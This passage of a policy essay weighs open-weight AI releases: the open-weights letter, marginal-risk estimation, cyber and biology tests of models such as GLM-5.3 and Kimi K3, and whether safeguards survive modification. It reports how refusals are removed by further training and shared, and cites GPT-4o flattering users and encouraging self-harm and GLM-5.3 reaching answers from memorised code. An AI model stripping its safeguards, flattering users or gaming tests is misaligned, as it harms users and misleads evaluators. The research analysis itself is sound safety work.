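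Openness keeps prices low partly because hosts compete to serve the same model, which pushes the price towards the cost of running it. That leaves little to pay for training. Moonshot seems to be trying to solve this problem by requiring large hosts of K3 to sign a separate agreement. Otherwise the money has to come from investors, a government or some other line of business, and funding from any of them could stop.

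### The letter of July 2026

Most of these arguments appear in Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026). The signatories argue that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without training their own or "paying frontier-model prices for every task". They expect more competition among developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud computing and applications. Customers would avoid being locked in to one provider and could keep control of their data.

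On safety, the signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They say open models let more people look for weaknesses and help defenders keep up with attackers. They concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they don't think prohibition is the right response. They ask the government to expand access to computing for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

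The letter doesn't mention China, although Axios reports that Kimi K3 prompted it. It also doesn't explain when a restriction stops being premature, so its signatories could accept the mandatory safety testing that Amodei wants. In his reply, published by Anthropic, he agrees with them that open weights expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He rejects their claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

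The first version had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the French developer Mistral. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) put the number at 235 by 2 August. The longer list under Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes OpenAI, Google, Amazon, SpaceX and EleutherAI. Anthropic was the only frontier AI company that declined to sign.

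In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) suspects that the signatories are motivated more by business interests than by their stated concern for democracy and American leadership. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and it may need those customers more as OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own chips. Replit sells services based on other companies' models and benefits when those models get cheaper. The longer list of signatories also includes the chipmakers AMD and Intel, and companies that rent out computing power or host models, such as CoreWeave and Together AI.

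It is harder to explain why OpenAI and Google signed the letter, because they mainly sell closed models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may be worried about the government deciding which models a company can offer. Anthropic has a simpler interest in limits on its open rivals, and that interest is stronger now that it is preparing to go public. But Amazon, which also runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, signed the letter. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) identifies Amazon as Anthropic's largest investor.

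Both sides have so much money at stake that we can't judge who is right by looking at self-interest, though it can help us predict how long a company will keep publishing its models. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* alongside Llama 3.1. He argued that developers need models they can control, and that Meta could afford to give its models away because selling access to them wasn't its business. He also didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had when building apps under Apple's rules.

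Less than two years later, Meta offered Muse Spark only through an API, and three months after that it signed the letter. These positions are consistent, because a company can defend everyone's right to publish weights without publishing all of its own. The 2024 essay was not a promise about Meta's future models. Tan and colleagues point out that companies like Meta can stop releasing models, or tighten the licences on new ones, whenever they like.

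### Do published weights spread power?

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that releasing AI models openly does not by itself spread power, because computing, data and distribution remain concentrated after a developer publishes its weights. Tan and colleagues agree that weights alone are "inert", since somebody has to run and adapt them and build a usable product around them. The companies with the most users also collect the most feedback, which they can use to improve their next model.

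Openness can even help the largest companies. Volunteers write tools and tests for open models, and developers of closed models can use this work for free. Smith and colleagues add that a company that controls a popular programming framework, such as PyTorch, influences how others build models. A dominant company can therefore publish a lot and still become harder to displace.

The United States can't recall GLM-5.3, but its control of chips gives it a lot of influence over how good the next open models will be. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the developer of the GLM models allegedly had to postpone releases after the United States tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies elsewhere in Asia. The article estimates that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could fall up to nine months behind.

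Part of the dispute is about what "democratisation" means. Seger and colleagues separate four things people mean by it, and publishing weights affects each differently.

| What people want to spread | What publishing weights does for it |
|---|---|
| Use of AI | Helps people who have the hardware or can pay a host |
| Development of AI | Lets people alter a model, though not train one from scratch |
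| Profits from AI | Lets hosts and app makers earn money, with no guarantee for anyone else |
| Decisions about AI | Nothing directly, since the developer decides alone whether to publish |

Seger and colleagues prioritise the last of these because it is the only one that gives affected people a say in the other three. If the public could decide, it might vote to restrict a model. They also argue that a technology's benefits can spread without the technology itself. For example, an AI system that discovers drugs could also discover toxins, and few people outside pharmaceutical research need to use it. A government could limit access to the system while making sure everyone can get the medicines. If "democratising AI" only means making it available, they would prefer a plainer phrase such as "broad accessibility".

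These critics are right that open weights are not enough to spread power, but they haven't shown that closed models would spread it better. Keeping the weights private leaves computing, data and distribution just as concentrated, and leaves the weights in the hands of a few companies too. The objection would be stronger if publication merely moved power from model developers to the owners of chips and data centres, and the list of signatories suggests that those owners expect to benefit. But companies hosting the same open model have to compete with one another to sell it, which the owner of a closed model does not have to do.

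### Public infrastructure

Tan and colleagues conclude that open-source AI needs support from public institutions. They compare open models to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that readers have to hire a private guide. Without public guides, only people who can pay get much out of the library. They want public money to fund running and adapting models as well as training them, and they want institutions such as universities, national laboratories and public utilities to host the resulting models. They also want private companies to make commitments on openness and safety, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

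Some groups have already trained models on public computers. BigScience trained BLOOM on the Jean Zay supercomputer in France, and the non-profit LAION trained image models on machines in Germany and Italy. In 2022, the most economical way to run EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX was on two high-end gaming cards, and fine-tuning it took much more computing power. Black and colleagues at EleutherAI wrote then that widespread access to models requires widespread access to computing. However, paying for one training run is much easier than serving millions of people every day, and the European language models show how quickly a public budget can be used up on small projects.

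Smith and colleagues held a workshop on responsible openness for which 75 people registered, more than half of them academics. Participants proposed shared public computing and "public option" AI systems, but their proposals differed on whether the law should require openness or make it conditional on the risk of harm. The organisers deliberately didn't seek consensus, so the results are useful for understanding the disagreements but not for judging what the public wants.

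Public hosting would also weaken the case for publishing weights to widen access and lower costs. A university or national laboratory could offer a model cheaply to everyone, with safeguards, and withdraw it if something went wrong. People who mainly care about access and cost could therefore support public hosting and still oppose publishing the most dangerous models. It would be less satisfactory to those who care about independence, because a public host, like a private one, can change its rules, and a government could shut the model down if it disliked what people did with it.

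## How much harm an open release adds

One reason for letting a kitchen shop sell knives was that an attacker could easily get one elsewhere. Similarly, if criminals can already do as much with a search engine or last year's model, publishing a new model changes little, however alarming its abilities look in isolation. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could do without it, and it must be substantial to justify limiting the release.

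In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out six steps for estimating how much harm an open release adds. They checked one existing study for each of seven kinds of misuse against these steps, and found the analysis incomplete in six. One of the six was a 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues that argued for limits on release. It described the threat of cyberattacks but gave no evidence that open models made it worse. The six studies couldn't show by themselves that open models add risk, though their conclusions may still be right.

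### Six steps, applied to cyberattack

Kapoor and colleagues worked through one part of a cyberattack in detail, the automated search for security flaws in software.

1. Identify the threat. An analyst has to specify who would attack, with what resources, and which part of the job they would give the model. A lone hacker works differently from a government. Finding flaws and writing malware also need separate analyses, though researchers often lump them together.
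2. Estimate the existing risk. Attackers have long used fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. They also have a natural advantage, since they need only one flaw and defenders have to worry about all of them.
3. List the existing defences. Careful organisations layer their defences so that one flaw doesn't expose everything. Companies pay outsiders to report flaws, and defenders can run the same search tools as attackers.
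4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open model. Dark-web sellers advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether these ran on open models.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the added risk. Defenders can build language models into their own tools, for instance to make a fuzzer cover more of a program.
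6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. This was reasonable in early 2024, but it depended on the assumptions in the last step, and models have since become much better at hacking.

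Kapoor and colleagues also warned against assuming that a closed model is safe. Someone who asks a hosted model to look for flaws may be an attacker or a legitimate tester, and the company can't always tell which. An analyst comparing publishing weights with hosting a model therefore has to estimate how often the host would stop an attacker.

Even a perfect estimate of marginal risk wouldn't be enough to decide whether to release a model. The framework doesn't include a method for weighing that risk against the benefits of release, and it covers only risks already identified.

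### Which baseline?

How much harm an open release adds depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that one kind of attack succeeds 2 percent of the time without AI, 3 percent of the time with existing open models, and 5 percent of the time with a new model that a developer wants to publish.

Suppose also that the developer could host the model instead, and that its safeguards would stop 60 percent of attackers. Those attackers would fall back on existing open models and succeed 3 percent of the time, while the rest would succeed 5 percent of the time. The average would be

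0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 5% = 3.8%.

| Publishing the weights, compared with | Added success rate | Added successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 3 points | 30 |
| Existing open models | 2 points | 20 |
| Hosting the new model | 1.2 points | 12 |

All three figures are correct. The last one is the harm added by publishing the weights once the developer has decided to give the public some kind of access. The other 0.8 points of the increase over existing open models would come from wide access alone, even if the weights never left the company.

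The table assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If the release also made attacks cheaper, and attempts doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 as a result, there would be 100 successes. Existing open models allow 30, so the release would add 70 successes rather than 20. Testing the model can't show how many more people will try.

Another weakness of comparing each release with existing open models is that every release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose a regulator permits any model that adds no more than 2 percentage points to the success rate of attacks. The new model passes, and the rate rises to 5 percent. Later models that raise it to 7 and then 9 percent also pass. After three more releases of this size, the rate is 15 percent, more than seven times what it was without AI, and the regulator has approved every release without ever deciding that 15 percent was acceptable.

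Developers already make comparisons like this. OpenAI did so before publishing gpt-oss, and under its new policy DeepSeek sorts models partly by how they compare with the best open model.

The obvious reply is to fix the baseline at a date. Kapoor and colleagues already let an analyst compare a release with baselines other than the status quo, including hypothetical ones. The regulator could take the open models available on 1 January, when the success rate was 3 percent, and permit a total rise of 5 percentage points. The models that take the rate to 5 and 7 percent would pass, but the one that takes it to 9 percent would fail. The regulator would also have to state how much added risk it will accept in total.

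However, a fixed baseline can lead to the wrong conclusion about a single model. Suppose a developer in another country publishes the 9 percent model anyway. A second, equally capable model would still fail the test, even though blocking it would now prevent very little. The baseline also becomes less useful over time, because defences change and nobody can observe how well attackers would do with only the old tools.

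Using both baselines therefore seems best. The current one shows what blocking a particular model would achieve, while the fixed one shows how far the total has risen and whether society needs better defences or stricter rules for the next model.

### Cyber capability in tests

Evidence about harm can come from tests of what a model can do, records of what people did with it, or forecasts. Most of the evidence on cyberattacks comes from tests.

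AISI's July 2026 comparison, which put leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones, used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technical person with little security knowledge to those for someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February.

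The other kind of test was a simulated attack on a whole network. One exercise, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model from the previous November. AISI considers these results weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a real attack would usually be harder. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

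The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although V4-Pro did much worse on the simulated network.

AISI's comparison doesn't measure marginal risk directly. Defenders can use a four-month lag to estimate how long they have to prepare, but not how many attacks will follow.

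The baseline for open models was already rising when AISI published it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's K3 reached step 17 of the attack in The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. K3 completed the attack in one of ten runs.

UK AISI and CAISI also used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, with credit for partial progress. But K3 never achieved the worst outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine. The leading closed models, with their safeguards off, did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited this result as a sign that alarm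 about open models might exceed the threat.

### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

The result for K3 was soon outdated as a measure of what open models could do. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported on 29 September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that Z.ai's next model could build complete attacks on its own, as Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview could. They judged that its weak safeguards significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too.

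*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. In August, Z.ai had reported a much wider gap in the ability to turn flaws into attacks, but it was comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a later model.

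Anthropic also ran an internal test of whether a model could take control of a vulnerable program. GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. The comparison with GLM-5.2 is closer to a measurement of marginal risk, because attackers could already download that model. Four successes are not many, but they are attacks that the earlier open model did not complete in the same test.

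Two experiments measured how much human work an attack still needed. In one, a researcher spent less than an hour over a day while GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working attack. In the other, a smaller version of the model built an attack from two publicly known flaws in eight hours, with 20 minutes of a researcher's time. Anthropic estimated the cost at $20.40 from Z.ai's API prices. The researchers presumably knew what to ask for and could recognise a promising result, so a beginner might do much worse.

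Anthropic competes with open models, so measurements from other sources are useful. In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet and estimated that it was about four months behind the American frontier. According to Kumari, Anthropic said its own findings broadly matched CAISI's. CAISI's comparison included American models that only vetted users could get, so for an attacker who couldn't pass the vetting, GLM-5.3 might be a bigger improvement than a four-month lag suggests.

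The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It was still far behind frontier models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, though the two sets of tests were not identical.

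Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. Its researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs they examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory. A model that remembers the original code can find the flaw by comparing it with the altered version. In some of these runs, though, the memory only confirmed what the model had already found, so the share of successes that depended on memory is lower than 80 percent. Irregular had also seen closed models reconstruct code from memory, so it isn't clear that memory makes open models look better relative to closed ones.

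This problem affects the search for planted flaws more than it affects Anthropic's browser experiment. A model can't have memorised a report of a flaw that nobody had discovered. Remembering similar code could still have helped it find the flaw, but that would help a real attacker too.

Many attackers can't afford the hardware to run a large model privately, but they could pay to use a hosted copy. The smaller model's attack would cost $20.40 through Z.ai's paid service, though the host could monitor that use.

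Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees with Amodei and wants the United States to develop more open models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The benefits of openness may justify developing more open models, but they don't contradict Anthropic's measurements.

### A released model can improve

Assessing a model on the day of its release can miss capabilities that further training adds later. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* model card gives an example. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training. Z.ai reports that it scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of turning software flaws into attacks, and that cyber capability developed faster than the company expected.

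GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so somebody else could in principle have started from them and made similar gains. An assessment of GLM-5.2 as released would have missed this possibility. Few groups have the computing power, data and skill to train a model as well as Z.ai can, so criminals are unlikely to do this often, but a well-funded government plausibly could. An estimate of marginal risk should therefore consider who might improve the model, as well as who might use it unchanged.

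### Documented attacks and forecasts

These tests show that some attacks have become easier to carry out, but they aren't evidence that anyone has used GLM-5.3 to commit a crime. Anthropic ran its experiments in isolated environments, and Irregular's networks were simulations. An attacker still has to choose a victim, get past the victim's defences, and gain enough from the attack to justify the effort.

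The lack of documented attacks using open models is only somewhat reassuring, because we might not see such attacks if they happened. The developer of a closed model can find attackers among its own customers and publish what they did. If someone runs an open model privately, the developer has no record of it, and the victim usually sees only the results. We should therefore expect official counts to miss more misuse of open models than of closed ones, so a higher count for closed models wouldn't show that they are more dangerous.

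Forecasts can only partly fill the gap. On 17 August, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic's later results make this more plausible. But Brockman was predicting what attackers would do, and only a record of attacks could show that he was right.

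### Biology

Randomised trials are much better than benchmarks for finding out whether a model helps people do something, and there is one in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 76 of them ordinary internet access, and the other 77 the same access plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work alone on five laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

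The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

Only nine people succeeded, which is too few to show whether the models helped or hurt. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

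Other measures favoured the AI group. Its members did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome they registered in advance.

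Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. This fits the point Kapoor and colleagues made in 2024 that information might not be the main barrier to a biological attack. They cited two earlier studies that found language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in getting the necessary information.

The trial doesn't show how much current models would help. Participants struggled with one task partly because the models often gave them wrong answers, and later models might do so less often. Better models would help less with clumsy handling or contaminated samples, although they might give better advice on those too. The trial also doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist or an organised group.

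Hong and colleagues tested closed models, so they didn't measure the effect of an open release directly. But the companies' safety classifiers, which screen requests for signs of misuse, were switched off, so in this respect the participants were in much the same position as someone running an open model. CAISI has since judged GLM-5.2, an open model, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, several months after the trial ended. Anyone can now download a model that is probably more capable overall than the ones the participants used, though a general score doesn't measure how well it would help in a laboratory.

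So in biology, the best evidence on human performance is a null result with wide uncertainty, from models that are now more than a year old. It doesn't prove that open models are safe, but it counts against the claim that AI already enables novices to make biological weapons, because these novices had eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory and did little better with AI than without it.

### Sexual imagery

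The clearest documented harm comes from image models, which people use to make sexual images of real people without their consent. These models are narrower than language models and much smaller than Kimi K3. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in February 2024 that people had used open models to make "vast amounts" of this material over the previous two years, and cited several incidents with identifiable victims.

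This abuse is older than open image models. People had long used Photoshop for it, and simpler face-swapping tools became popular in the 2010s. By 2020, users of a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. So the number of fake images in circulation doesn't measure the marginal risk of open release.

Open image models nevertheless let users fine-tune them to produce images of a particular person, and once somebody had shared a fine-tuned model, people with no skill in editing photographs could use it. Many ran on an ordinary laptop or even a phone. The developer of a closed image model can block such requests, though not perfectly, while users of an open one can easily get round its restrictions. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable and that good defences would be hard to find.

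"Vast amounts" is imprecise, and we can't tell from it how many victims would have been spared if the developers had kept their models closed. But unlike the cyber tests, this evidence concerns harm that real people have already suffered, and we know how open models contributed to it.

Kapoor and colleagues listed sexual images of children among the established concerns about open models, and warned that AI-made ones might overwhelm the police. That warning is a forecast, while the abuse of adults' images that they describe had already happened.

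Image models are also a real example of the shifting baseline. People who want to make abusive images can keep using the models they already have, so another open model of similar quality might add little to the considerable harm from earlier releases. If we compared each new model only with existing ones, we could find every recent release acceptable and overlook their combined harm.

For the same reason, Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally too late to stop the spread of general image models. They favoured action against versions adapted for abuse and against the images themselves. The charity Stop NCII already coordinates the removal of known images across online platforms.

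### What would settle the matter

A larger biology trial would help. By the usual calculation, it would need about 630 novices, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's success rate. It should use current models and include a third group with an open model, to show how much of any benefit is available without a company's permission. Adding that group would require still more people.

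For cyberattacks, the most useful evidence would be incident data that record which model was used. A good record would include these facts:

- the model and version, and whether anyone had altered it
- whether the attacker used a hosted service or a private copy
- which parts of the attack the model carried out
- whether the attacker had managed similar attacks before
- what harm followed, including none if the attack failed

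Investigators won't always be able to find out. They might learn it from a seized computer, a host's logs, or software the attacker left behind on the victim's network. An incomplete sample would still be useful if they recorded unknown cases as unknown instead of assuming that no AI was involved.

An attacker who used GLM-5.3 might have succeeded without it, so knowing which model was used isn't enough to show how much harm its release added. Researchers could estimate the number of added attacks by comparing attacks that the new model makes easier with attacks that it doesn't. Suppose the first kind rises from 100 a month to 150 after a release, while the second rises from 100 to 120. If both would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the release accounts for about 30 extra attacks a month. That assumption could be wrong, particularly if defenders improve faster against one kind than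 the other, so researchers would want to repeat the comparison for several releases.

Police forces and the charities that handle reports of abusive images could record the same kind of information, including whether each image came from an open model, a closed one or older software. They see the images directly, so they may produce useful numbers sooner than anyone investigating cyberattacks.

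## Whether safeguards last once anyone can modify the model

Companies that run closed models limit misuse by filtering requests and answers, monitoring use, and closing accounts. The refusals a model learned in training, and any gaps in its knowledge, also limit misuse. When a developer publishes the weights, those refusals and gaps are included in the download, but the developer's filters and monitoring don't apply to copies that other people run.

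*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can publish its filters too, but anyone who runs the model can switch them off. The developer also loses the chance to correct its mistakes. In April 2025, outside testers found that an updated GPT-4o was flattering users excessively and encouraging self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI couldn't do that with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

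### Refusals

Further training can remove a model's refusals. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (*TamperBench*, 2026) tested 21 open models, including five with extra defences against such training. They made every model comply with harmful requests while preserving at least nine-tenths of its score on a test of general ability.

One person can remove a model's refusals and share the modified version with everybody. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals have appeared since its release, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, so someone who wants one doesn't need to know how to train a model. The same is true of every safeguard inside a model. If one costs $100,000 to undo, most criminals can't afford it, but they can still use the result if somebody else pays and shares it.

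Refusals are still worth having in an open model because many people will run it unmodified. But Özcan and colleagues warned in *Beyond the Binary* that users can also weaken these refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Prompting cannot make a model reveal something it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would remain ignorant after someone tried to teach it the missing knowledge. The test used specialised but fairly harmless biology as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons.

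1. They drew up a list of telltale terms and removed every training document that contained at least two of them. This was about 8 percent of the documents.
2. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on the full text, using 550 billion tokens each time.
3. They compared the models on the specialised biology and on general knowledge.
4. They tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, using about 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 training steps.

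The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two biology tests, and filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge. They also resisted retraining more than ten times as long as models with earlier defences. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those earlier defences, but it did not supply the knowledge the filtered models lacked.

However, a model can use information that was missing from its training if someone supplies it in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the biology questions. They note that somebody who can easily find the passage can also read it without a model's help. But a model might be much better than a novice at finding and combining many such passages. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model with no training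 in a field does this as well as one trained in it. Supplying information this way would also help a legitimate virologist, who could give the model the papers left out of its training.

Ten thousand steps is also not very many. The retraining took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that training longer would cost little. They think good training text may be harder to get than computing power. They took their biology text and questions from a larger collection of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 in total, and material on real weapons might be harder to assemble.

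Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes one that catches 98 percent of the unwanted documents, but only 44 percent of what it removes is unwanted. If a filter with this record removed 84 of every 1,000 documents, about 37 of them would be on the dangerous subject and 47 would be harmless. It would miss fewer than one unwanted document per 1,000 screened, but in a collection of 100 million that adds up to about 75,000.

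### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, discarded less useful training data by removing single words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for the knowledge to be removed and tried to preserve biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent fraction was only about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better as the models got larger.

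In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and, as a second layer of protection, used some of them at regular intervals during training to push the model away from predicting medical text well. They then counted how many tokens of medical text such a model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
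|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million weights | 130,000 tokens | 390,000 tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1.58 million | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2.09 million | 20 |

The trend is encouraging, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training text. Filtering alone also looks much weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, though the models are smaller and predicting medical papers is probably easier to relearn than answering specialised questions. Even so, the 300 million tokens from *Deep Ignorance* should not be treated as a general figure for how long filtering lasts.

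In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that the tamper resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* comes from missing knowledge at all, though their evidence consists of short training runs with three repeats.

Kimi K3 is about 1,500 times larger than the largest model in Rathi and Radford's experiments. Filtering may work extremely well at that size, but larger models may also learn more from the few documents a filter misses. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models will need stricter filtering.

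### Training a model to resist changes

Tamper resistance is a model's ability to keep its safeguards when someone tries to alter it. Developers can train for this directly, aiming for a model that relearns harmful behaviour only slowly, or that loses so much general ability in the process that it is no longer worth using.

So far, these defences have done much worse in independent tests than in their developers' own. Casper and colleagues write that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while independent testers have needed at most several hundred steps to overcome the defences. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The five specially defended models in *TamperBench* lost their refusals like the others, but their defences were meant to protect refusals, and Hossain and colleagues didn't test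 models with missing knowledge.

Training of this kind may be more useful combined with filtering. O'Brien and colleagues tried circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject. It stopped their models from using biology passages that a user supplied, which filtering couldn't do. But no combination of defences they tried worked when they both retrained the model and gave it the passages, as a serious attacker presumably would.

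Casper and colleagues conclude that practical defences can, at best, make harmful changes burdensome enough to deter people. They aren't sure even this is possible, because thousands of steps of retraining may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

A developer can test a safeguard that might not last by removing it before release and seeing how dangerous the model becomes. OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but unable to train such a model from scratch. They removed the larger gpt-oss model's refusals, then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

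They compared the results with those of three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On biology tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1. In hacking, it scored below o3, and no model got through any of the simulated networks without hints.

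OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model didn't reach High in either area. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a little to the biological abilities of open models without substantially advancing them.

The comparison with other open models was probably biased against gpt-oss, since Wallace and colleagues didn't give those models the same harmful training. The test might also have missed what a better attacker could do, because the researchers used fairly simple tools and didn't try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

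Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI compared its model with a shifting baseline, relied on its own framework, and had no external oversight. SecureBio helped with the measurements, but OpenAI set the threshold, judged the results and made the decision. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that small additions like this one could raise the baseline to a dangerous level.

Even so, this was much better than other developers reported. As of August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy requires testing without the safeguards on its servers, but this is a weaker check unless the testers also modify the model.

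### Which dangers can these defences address?

Filtering training data is most likely to work on specialised scientific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a developer can remove it and leave most of the model's general skill intact. Filtering is less suited to toxic language, because a model needs no rare facts to be abusive. O'Brien and colleagues also discuss earlier experiments in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. Filtering is probably less suited to fraud too, because a model can write a convincing lie with the same general skill it uses to write a good business letter.

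The filter also has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological material in gpt-oss's training, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on its biology scores. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model trained on half as much material about a subject can still learn it. But a thorough filter does more damage to related knowledge. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, suppressing medicine also made the model somewhat worse at biology, though much less than at medicine. Removing virology may likewise make a model less useful to vaccine developers.

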